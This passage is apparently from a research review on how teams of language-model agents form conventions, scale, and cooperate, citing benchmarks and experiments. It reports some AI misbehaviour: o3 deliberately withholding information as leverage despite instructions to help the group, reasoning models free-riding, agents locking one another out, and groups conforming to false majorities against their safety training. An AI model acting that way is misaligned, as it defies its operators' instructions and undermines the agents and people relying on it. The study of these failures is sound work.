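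Two differences help explain why De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite effect of group size. Their agents read a list that grew with the group, and the majority force weakened as the list grew, while Flint and colleagues' agents always had at most five interactions to consider. De Marzo and colleagues also defined agreement more strictly. They required every agent to hold the same opinion, while Flint and colleagues required 98% of recent interactions to succeed. In a group of a thousand agents with seven dissenters, about 98.6% of random meetings would produce a match, so the group would meet only Flint and colleagues' definition.

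### Who meets whom

In all these experiments, agents can meet any other agent or see everyone, but real agents deal mostly with the same few partners. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) notes that the time to consensus in the naming game depends on how tightly clustered the network is and how many steps separate its members. *Phase transition and fast agreement in Naming Game* (2013) describes how, on a flat grid where agents meet only their neighbours, striped regions with different names form and slow consensus.

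In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested what happens when software chooses the pairs. Most of their groups had ten agents, which picked one of ten made-up words in each of 200 rounds. None of the 45 groups without a memory of partners' choices ended in agreement. Groups of Qwen2.5-32B agents that had this memory and were paired at random agreed in all 18 runs.

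The same model never reached agreement in 126 runs where the software paired only agents with similar preferences, even though every agent had a partner in every round. Once two camps formed, agents from different camps stopped meeting. A system that matches agents with partners that already work the same way could accidentally prevent agreement too. Deliberately pairing agents that disagreed restored agreement in this model.

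Agents that ran on different models could interact and still fail to agree on a word. In one group, two Yi-1.5 agents worked with eight agents from the Qwen and TinyLlama families. Under several ways of pairing, the group repeatedly ended with eight agents using "sol" and two using "vel". When Yi agents met a different word, they used it in the next round at most 3% of the time, and the others adopted a Yi agent's word at most 5.7% of the time. Yet groups of only Yi agents, with memory and random pairing, agreed in 17 of 18 runs. Each company's agents may therefore have a working convention among themselves but fail to form a common one with another company's agents.

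Agreement can also be temporary. In all 72 matched settings, Qwen2.5-14B groups reached agreement and then lost it, and only 31 had regained it by the end of the run. Groups of the larger model lost agreement in 3 of the 72. The smaller model gave much more weight to the last item in its memory, so one recent mismatch could outweigh several matches. These were small open models in small groups, but the results suggest that operators should keep checking a convention after it forms.

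### Agents that match because they share training

Agents can form a convention without a common origin. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026), each agent had its own small neural network and no access to the others'. A speaker named an object in a scene, and a listener guessed which object the speaker meant. The agents developed a shared vocabulary by learning from each interaction.

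Copies of one language model can also make the same choice without interacting. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop, agents given no guidance on subject titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm had to create something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which renders realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents in the swarm could talk to one another, those working on similar projects still ran into similar failures.

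No agent made its choice because it expected others to do the same, so none of this is a convention in Lewis's sense. Two agents drawn at random from the 30 had a 35% chance of both having picked the branch name "mvp-game-loop", without exchanging a message. This overlap would have helped if they had needed to find each other's work, but each needed its own branch, so the shared habit caused collisions.

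The same thing happened on a larger scale in the job-queue experiment, where agents started programs that requested a slot in a shared system 30 times a second. This may help an agent if the others send requests rarely, but when all of them did it in one run, the system received more than 20,000 requests for each job it accepted.

Anthropic's agents could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Similarity can be a reason to cooperate, but these agents didn't benefit from theirs.

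Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and often run on different models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

### When sameness helps and when it multiplies an error

Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 1% chance of misreading an instruction. On average, about ten will misread it, whether they err independently or all make the same mistake together. If they err independently, the number of errors will almost never exceed 25. If they all err together, there is a 99% chance that none of them misreads the instruction and a 1% chance that all thousand do.

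| The group fails if | Chance of failure, independent errors | Chance of failure, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| any agent errs | 99.996% | 1% |
| more than 50 agents err | almost zero | 1% |

Sameness therefore helps when the agents' work has to fit together, as when a thousand agents must all read a file format the same way. It hurts when the group relies on most of its members being right, as in a vote or a set of independent checks. It also hurts when agents compete for something only a few can have, even if none of them makes a mistake.

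Agents that begin with different views can come to agree by following one another. Dolan describes a preprint in which models answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own but often gave a wrong answer after hearing that a group had chosen it. They conformed more when the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than of "kids" or "chatbots". A second preprint, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), simulated groups of 50 agents. According to Dolan, these groups often became stuck on positions that went against their members' preferences or safety training, because chance had created a false majority early on. A few stubborn agents could also push a group into such a position, and the group stayed there after they left. Neither preprint has passed peer review.

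More contact doesn't reliably correct such errors. Saab and Abdallah had groups of six Qwen2.5-7B agents answer 100 difficult test questions while seeing only their partners' answers. With random pairs, all six agreed on a wrong answer in 27.8% of runs and on the right one in 13.8%. When the software paired similar agents, these figures fell to 18% and 8%. About a third of answers were correct with either pairing method. Contact mainly turned disagreement into agreement, so an operator who trusted unanimous answers to these questions would usually have been wrong.

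Identical agents can avoid collisions by using the same rule with different random numbers. If each of n agents requests a slot with probability 1/n, exactly one requests it about 37% of the time, even in a very large group. A program should generate the numbers, because copies of a language model asked to choose at random may all make the same choice, as the populations that always settled on "A" suggest.

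Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. Running several model families would make shared errors less likely, but it can also stop a common convention from forming, as happened in Saab and Abdallah's mixed groups. An operator can avoid much of this trade-off by using different models for judgement while specifying the file formats and labels in every agent's instructions.

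## What coordination costs as teams of agents grow

Coordination takes resources even when no agent has a reason to cheat. Agents that share a goal still have to divide the work, pass on results and avoid undoing what others have done. Since these teams don't have to catch defectors, researchers can use them to measure how much overhead comes from the number of agents alone.

### Four ways to connect a team

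A team's *communication structure* determines which agents exchange messages.

- **All-to-all**: every agent talks to every other agent.
- **Hub**: every agent talks only to one coordinator.
- **Tree**: each agent reports to one coordinator above it, and each coordinator has a limited number of agents below it.
- **Shared board**: agents post messages in one place, such as a forum, and read what others have posted.

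Suppose a thousand agents each write one 500-token report per round. In the tree, each coordinator has up to ten agents below it.

| Structure | Links | Most reports any agent reads per round | Steps between the farthest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 499,500 | 999 | 1 |
| Hub | 999 | 999 (the coordinator) | 2 |
| Tree | 999 | 11 | 6 |
| Shared board | 1,000 | 999 (if it reads everything) | 2 |

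In the all-to-all network, which the classic form of fault-tolerant voting uses, every agent reads about 500,000 tokens per round. With a hub, only the coordinator reads that much, but the other agents have to wait for it. A 128,000-token context window is full after 256 reports. A shared board needs few links, but it saves reading only if agents can tell which posts to skip.

In the tree, no agent reads more than 5,500 tokens per round, however large the team is, but each coordinator has to condense ten reports into one. The agent at the top reads 5,000 tokens that summarize 999 agents, or about five tokens per agent. That is enough to find the largest number in a dataset, because the answer takes no more space than any one agent's candidate, but far too little to spot a conflict between two lines of code.

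### When another agent lowers output

Suppose each agent does 100 units of work per hour, and each pair of agents in an all-to-all team uses up 5 units per hour keeping each other informed. The net output of n agents is then

100n − 5n(n − 1)/2.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) points out that an operator deciding whether to add an agent needs to consider only that agent's marginal effect. An agent that joins a team of n adds 100 units of work and n links, each of which uses up 5 units, so net output changes by 100 − 5n. Adding an agent therefore increases net output for teams smaller than 20, leaves it unchanged at 20, and reduces it above 20.

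In a tree, each new agent adds only one link. Net output for n agents is 100n − 5(n − 1), so each new agent adds 95 units.

| Agents (n) | Work before overhead | Net output, all-to-all | Net output, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 450 | 480 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 775 | 955 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,050 | 1,905 |
| 21 | 2,100 | 1,050 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 825 | 2,855 |
| 41 | 4,100 | 0 | 3,900 |

The all-to-all team does best with 20 or 21 agents, when about half its work goes into coordination. With 41 agents, it produces nothing. In general, if each agent produces w and each pair spends c on coordination, adding an agent lowers net output once the team has more than w/c members. More capable agents raise this limit only if their output grows faster than the effort of keeping one another informed. That effort may be large for language models, since Anthropic notes that an agent uses about as many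 resources to pass on context as to act on it.

A tree of agents, like a hierarchy of supervisors, can lose information at each level. Suppose each coordinator directs ten agents, and the information lost at each extra level wastes 10% of the team's output. Making the team ten times larger adds one level, so output grows about ninefold instead of tenfold. Three full levels hold 111 agents. Adding a 112th starts a fourth level and lowers output, and the team needs more than a dozen agents beyond the original 111 to recover the loss.

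All this assumes that each new agent adds computing power. If the operator has a fixed number of tokens to divide among the team, another agent adds overhead but no capacity. The team can then outperform a single agent only if dividing the work makes better use of the same tokens.

### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team under such a fixed budget, giving each the same tools, prompts and total computing. It tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first kind of team had a hub, in the second every agent debated with every other, and the third combined a hub with some direct messages between agents. In the fourth, the agents worked without communicating, and a program joined their answers together.

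| Task | Single agent | Team with a hub | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

The financial questions were easy to split into parts. One agent could study news about regulation, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on its operations, while the hub combined their findings. A single agent went through the sources one at a time and covered fewer of them.

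Crafting in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents' messages to each other used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

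Across all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, with results ranging from 70% worse to 81% better. Teams tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This pattern held up better than the study's other findings under stricter statistical checks, but it has exceptions. For example, all-to-all teams raised the score on office tasks from 63% to 66%.

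Kim and colleagues also report that teams without communication amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a hub. These figures estimate the extra computing caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The share of tasks that failed, a more direct measure, was about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent.

### How work grows with team size

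A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns to finish a task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Teams without communication took 11.4, all-to-all teams 26.1, teams with a hub 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to such averages:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

According to this formula, doubling a large team multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3. The formula gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but both figures are extrapolations, because the main experiments used no more than four agents. It also leaves out the communication structure. With three agents, teams in which every agent could communicate with every other took more than twice as many turns as teams without communication, so the formula gives a poor estimate for any particular design.

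From the curve, Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four members. Their test of teams with up to nine agents only partly supports this. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven in the all-to-all structure, and gained little beyond five with a hub.

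In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, partly because everyone has more people to talk to. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the same effect in teams of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications using the Kimi K2 model. As teams grew, tokens per agent fell and then rose, with the lowest point at around eight agents in most projects.

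Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so the same application took the fewest tokens with one agent. The team size reported as most efficient had only the lowest average tokens per agent, which is a misleading measure of efficiency. Suppose a project needs 64 units of work regardless of team size, plus n² units of coordination for n agents. The average per agent, 64/n + n, is lowest at eight agents, while the total, 64 + n², is lowest at one. A larger team justifies the extra tokens only if it produces a better application or finishes sooner, and the scaling experiment measured neither.

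In a separate test, Wu and colleagues organised specialised agents around a central coordinator. The agents completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older framework in which agents take roles such as product manager and engineer, but they used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. In a comparison with Claude Code as the single agent, the team completed 86% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82%. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer. The test did not vary the size of the team, so it doesn't show whether a coordinator keeps overhead from growing as teams grow.

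### When each agent holds part of the data

A team may be unavoidable when the data won't fit into one agent's context. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, divided datasets equally among 2 to 100 agents, each of which had to work out an answer that depended on the others' data. The 30 tasks came in three types:

- **Aggregation**: the agents combine small results, for example to find the largest number.
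- **Neighbours**: each agent mainly needs a result from the agents next to it, as when computing a running total.
- **Reshuffling**: any agent may need data from any other, as when sorting a list.

The table gives the success rates of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three open models tested.

| Agents (n) | Aggregation | Neighbours | Reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% |
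| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% |

The dataset grew with the team, so the decline reflects both more data and more agents. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. With GPT-OSS-120B and enough data for ten agents, the single agent solved 77% of aggregation tasks, 73% of neighbour tasks and 60% of reshuffling tasks. The team of ten solved 51%, 22% and 9%. With enough data for a hundred agents, the single agent solved only 10% to 20%, but still did better than the team on all three types.

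The agents often chose a sensible structure without instructions. To find the largest number, they sent their results to one agent, and to compute running totals, they talked mostly to their neighbours. In reshuffling tasks, however, teams did worse when a leader emerged, because the leader had to process the whole dataset and became a bottleneck.

The total number of messages grew more slowly than quadratically with team size. The published figures imply that each DeepSeek agent sent about 3 messages in a team of two, 11 in a team of ten and 14 in a team of a hundred. Each agent wrote only about a quarter more tokens per round in teams of a hundred than in teams of five. That count excludes the tokens agents read, which can grow much faster when every agent broadcasts to all the others.

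Overhead was low partly because agents had stopped coordinating. In 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues examined, agents submitted answers before they had gathered enough information. One agent answered 208 after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114. In 30% of runs, agents failed to settle on one answer, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. Counting messages per agent would not have revealed any of these failures.

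All three were open models run on the researchers' own computers, so the success rates may understate what the best current models can do. The gap between aggregation and reshuffling is more likely to last, because sorting requires more communication than finding a maximum, whichever model the agents use.

### Time lost to waiting

Agents also lose time when they must agree before anyone can act. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three and six agents in a game where they collected resources and made tools. Collecting the rarer resources required better tools and several agents acting together. The game advanced only once every agent had a plan, and each game had a real-time limit, so time spent talking left less time for playing.

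Some teams did not communicate, some had a leader, and in others the agents spoke in turn before acting. The table shows average scores over five games.

| Model and structure | 3 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no communication | 809 | 691 |
| GPT-5.4, leader | 267 | 230 |
| GPT-5.4, speaking in turn | 182 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no communication | 147 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, leader | 39 | 142 |
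| GPT-5.4 mini, speaking in turn | 29 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout, no communication | 30 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Scout, leader | 24 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout, speaking in turn | 18 | 20 |

The delay is clearest when agents speak in turn. A team of three GPT-5.4 agents completed 54 steps of the game before time ran out, while a team of six completed 21. The number of messages rose only from 27 to 37, so most of the loss came from waiting rather than extra messages. Later speakers also tended to follow earlier ones, which slowed the team's move to more valuable resources.

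In teams of six, having a leader helped weaker models somewhat. Llama's score rose from 33 without communication to 51 with a leader. GPT-5.4's agents already made workable plans on their own, so stopping to coordinate mainly left them less time to carry out those plans.

Scores varied widely between games. GPT-5.4's fall from 809 to 691 is much smaller than the usual variation and could be chance, while its fall from 182 to 35 is harder to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues also tried a more selective method. Software predicted when a group's plans would fail and opened a discussion only for the agents involved. This improved results but added messages and decision time.

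### Swarms that share a forum or a codebase

Searching for security flaws in software suits a large team, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic gave 45 agents their own machines, a shared forum and the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

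With the Mythos Preview model, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 tokens per flaw. The swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw. But the independent agents had to search the core directories, and roughly half of the swarm's findings lay outside them. Within the core directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

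The forum and the reviews therefore seem to have made up for the resources they used, but without making the search of the same code much more efficient. The swarm's larger advantage came from searching wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. Its agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The experiment can't show how much of the advantage required cooperation, because Anthropic did not test independent agents that were free to search anywhere. The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

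The work of building a single product is harder to divide. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes to the game as *pull requests*, which the team could merge into the main version. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their requests, and the drop was steepest with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The 80-agent teams opened 876 requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but closed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

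Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their requests, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles in the prompt made little difference. Every team, including those with high merge rates, produced a game that was hard to understand and ran at a speed unsuited to human players.

### Local messages and shared traces

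Agents can avoid most communication if each one needs to know only about its surroundings. In one test in Chen, Zhao and colleagues' *MACRO-LLM* (2026), language-model agents controlled a line of vehicles that had to stay a steady distance apart. Each agent exchanged messages only with the agents directly ahead and behind. Along with proposed actions, it sent an average of the vehicle states it knew about and a measure of how much they varied. The receiver merged these figures with its own, so the summary stayed the same length however many vehicles it covered.

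No agent has more than two neighbours in such a line, so the number of messages per agent in each round doesn't grow with the team. But information travels only one vehicle further with each round of negotiation, so it needs 30 rounds to get from the front of a line of 32 to the back.

When Chen and colleagues increased the line from 8 vehicles to 32, all the vehicles still settled at the right distance within 40 seconds. The average gap error fell from 1.24 to 0.73, partly because a long line contains more vehicles that have already settled. The variation in the gaps rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.43. In another test, the language model set the overall strategy while simpler software handled moment-to-moment control. The system made 90% fewer calls to the language model and still coordinated better than two competing methods.

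An average can hide important differences. If the vehicles ahead are slowing down and those behind are speeding up, their average speed may look normal. An agent can detect this from the measure of variation, and separate averages for the vehicles ahead and behind are more accurate.

Agents can also coordinate without sending messages, through traces they leave where they work, which biologists call *stigmergy*. An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail, and other ants that come across the trail follow it. A coding agent can similarly leave a note in a file about an unfinished change. Only agents that open the file have to read the note, so the amount each agent reads depends on how many files it uses and how many notes they contain, and doesn't increase when agents are added elsewhere in the codebase.

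Traces are less useful when every agent needs information from all the others. In *SILO-BENCH*, agents that could communicate only through shared files succeeded less often than agents that sent direct messages. This was true for all three models, and with DeepSeek the success rates were 32% for shared files and 39% for direct messages. Most of the tasks required agents to combine information from the whole team, so checking a few files was not enough.

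### Which tasks keep overhead low

The main influence on overhead is how many other agents' work each agent needs to know about.

| How the parts depend on one another | Suitable structure | Coordination per agent as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, as in searching separate code | No communication until the end | Constant |
| Through a short summary, as in finding a maximum | Tree | Constant, with more delay |
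| Only on neighbours, as in a line of vehicles | Links between neighbours, or traces | Constant per round, with more rounds for distant news |
| Each on all the others, as in sorting | All-to-all, or a hub in small teams | Grows with n |
| Each step on the one before, as in crafting | A single agent | Extra agents add overhead but little output |

Designers can sometimes change these dependencies. Suppose 80 agents work on one codebase where any change may affect any other. At 5 units per pair, coordinating all 3,160 pairs would take 15,800 units per hour, nearly twice the 8,000 units of work the agents can do. If the designer splits the code into eight modules with ten agents each, and one agent from each module talks to the other modules, only 388 pairs need to coordinate. That takes 1,940 units and leaves 6,060 for other work. The saving lasts as long as the modules exchange data in a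 fixed way. If that changes, every agent whose code relies on it has to find out.

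## Whether more capable agents cooperate better

A more capable agent can make a team's work easier by planning further ahead and misunderstanding less. But it may choose not to coordinate even when it can, and it may also be better at hiding a breach.

### Combining what each agent knows

Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same two points for A, and each also knows one point for B that the others don't. Each agent knows two points for A and one for B, but together they know two for A and four for B.

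This kind of problem is called a *hidden profile*. Anthropic gave groups of four agents hidden-profile choices about hiring, investments and property, let them talk, and then had them vote. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on other Claude models did so in only 17–36%, which is worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

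A second test rewarded distrust. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the researchers did not warn the listener. Because the reports overlapped, the liar eventually contradicted an honest scout. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

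An agent that trusted everyone more would do better with hidden profiles and worse with the lying scout. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, so its advantage can't come simply from being more or less trusting. Because newer models did better in both, these tests give little support to Anthropic's conclusion that coordination doesn't follow naturally from intelligence. Stronger evidence comes from Mythos agents with conflicting instructions, which often locked one another out before agreeing to a truce.

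### A strong player can be a weak teammate

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) measured coordination separately from other skills. Its benchmark, ALEM, puts teams of three agents in a survival game where they explore, craft, trade and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time.

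The table shows results for seven of the thirteen models on the hardest setting, as a percentage of the highest possible score. All three agents in a team ran on the same model.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7% | 8.3% |
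| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.4 came second on ordinary tasks but coordinated no better than Llama 3.3, a much weaker model. Size alone did not predict coordination either. Qwen3.5's 122-billion-parameter version scored about the same as its 27-billion-parameter version. However, the larger version uses only about 10 billion parameters at a time, so parameter counts are a rough guide to capability.

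Across all thirteen models, those that did better on ordinary tasks usually coordinated better too, with a rank correlation of about 0.67, though GPT-5.4 was an exception. In the majority-following experiments, stronger models could also reach full agreement in larger groups.

Messages mattered most for coordination. When Tessera and colleagues stopped Gemini agents from communicating, the agents' coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while their score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Reducing Gemini's reasoning to the lowest setting cut its coordination score to 9.7%. The agents often used messages to agree on timing, and they wrote down plans for several turns ahead.

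Adding a strong model to a team did not make its partners coordinate better. All six mixed-model teams scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, than the average of their models' scores in single-model teams. These results come from a single game, with no Claude models and only ten runs per setting for Gemini and GPT-5.4.

### When helping costs nothing

An agent that can coordinate may still decline to help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a setting where no agent could gain by refusing. Ten copies of one model worked in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of the 100 pieces of information scattered among the agents. A public directory listed who held each piece.

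Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks for free, as often as they liked, and they kept any piece they sent. Each agent earned $10,000 for every task it submitted and nothing for helping, but its instructions were to maximise the revenue of the whole system and cooperate with the others. A simple program that always did all three actions without delay completed about 204 tasks, which serves as the optimum.

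A team could fall short because its agents withheld information, or because they failed to ask for it or to submit their work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software requested every missing piece of information, a low score pointed to agents that didn't answer. When software instead answered every request truthfully, a low score pointed to agents that didn't ask or submit properly. The table gives each team's output as a share of the optimum.

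| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. With answers automated, o3 reached 95%, so it was clearly able to do the work. Its private notes also suggest that it withheld information deliberately. About 39% of them contained phrases about withholding or leverage, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 contained none. Yadav and colleagues caution that such notes may justify a choice without having caused it.

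The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker. Without automation, it answered 95% of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Unwillingness alone can't explain that drop, because more requests shouldn't make a team do worse. With automated requests, o3-mini agents submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95%. The number of requests may have distracted them.

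Across the eight models, output had almost no correlation (r = 0.16) with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The experiment shows that a capable model can fail to cooperate even when it loses nothing by helping, but not that capability generally makes models less cooperative.

### What an instruction or a bonus can fix

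Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was a protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. The other was a $1,000 bonus for each piece of information an agent shared.

The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, while the protocol raised it to 63. Every other model gained more from the protocol. GPT-5-mini went from 79 tasks to 157 with the protocol and 137 with the bonus, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 94 to 166 with the protocol and 137 with the bonus. Neither the protocol nor the bonus made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Sonnet 4, which already shared willingly.

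The protocol adds three short instructions to each agent's prompt, however many agents there are. Each task needs four pieces, so an operator could pay up to $4,000 in bonuses for a task worth $10,000. It therefore makes sense to try clear instructions first and pay bonuses only to agents that still withhold.

A third change hid public notices, the other agents' revenue and each agent's own earlier notes. It more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's small output but lowered Sonnet 4's by 15%, perhaps because Sonnet 4 had used the information to coordinate.

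Doubling the team from 10 to 20 agents raised the optimum to about 400 tasks. As a share of the optimum, output fell from 79% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 51% for Sonnet 4, while o3's stayed at about 18%. DeepSeek-R1 teams completed no more tasks with 20 agents than with 10. Yadav and colleagues report a much steeper fall in "pipeline efficiency", from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that comparison is misleading because their 10-agent figures measure the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while their 20-agent figures match output as a share of the optimum.

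### Reasoning and free-riding

An agent in a social dilemma can gain by not cooperating, and reasoning may help it notice this. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), models played a single round of a four-player public goods game in which contributing 100 points left the giver 50 points worse off. The table shows how often models contributed in 100 trials.

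| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, its Thinking version) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 99% | 93% |

Making GPT-4o work through 15 steps before answering cut its cooperation rate from 96% to 33%. This is more direct evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation than a comparison between two models, which may differ in other ways.

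Li and Shirado also ran ten-round games with different mixes of GPT-4o and o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In evenly split groups, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more, but cooperation still ended below 50%.

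*Corrupted by Reasoning* gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't. Each agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Agents in the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewards or punishments. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

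With o1-mini, 69% of agents were free riders, meaning they contributed at most 5 of their 20 tokens. With o1-preview, 51% were. The four models without special reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, produced no free riders.

For o3-mini, by contrast, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the average contribution from 9.3 tokens to 12.6 but lowered earnings from 43.7 tokens per round to 37.0. That is less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody contributed or punished anyone. At high effort, agents used punishments more often relative to rewards, which probably used up much of what cooperation produced.

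Neither study told the models whose payoff to maximise, so both measured the models' default behaviour. Game theory also predicts that a player maximising only its own points will free-ride in a single round. This free-riding is therefore less troubling than o3's failure to share after Yadav and colleagues had told it to help the group. All the models in these three studies are now old.

### What newer models do

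*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), the closest thing to a replication on newer models, tested 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. The company that trained a model accounted for more of the variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time.

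Larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones from the same company. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 48.4%. Across generations, cooperation rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, but it fell sharply among OpenAI's small models. A company that upgrades its agents therefore can't assume that the new ones will treat others as the old ones did.

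The models differed much less in games where they only had to match choices. This again suggests that being able to coordinate and being willing to cooperate are separate traits.

Results from other 2026 tests are also mixed. In a public goods game reported in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one contributed less. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compared two open OpenAI models without letting them reason first. When they could see 80 past rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, the smaller model cooperated 25% of the time and the larger one always did.

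How researchers write the prompt may also affect such results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests the effects of the persona's format, the wording of the rules and the format of the history given to the model, using GPT-5.2 and three other models. A difference of a few percentage points between two models in a single version of a game is therefore weak evidence about either model.

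### Checking an agent more capable than the checker

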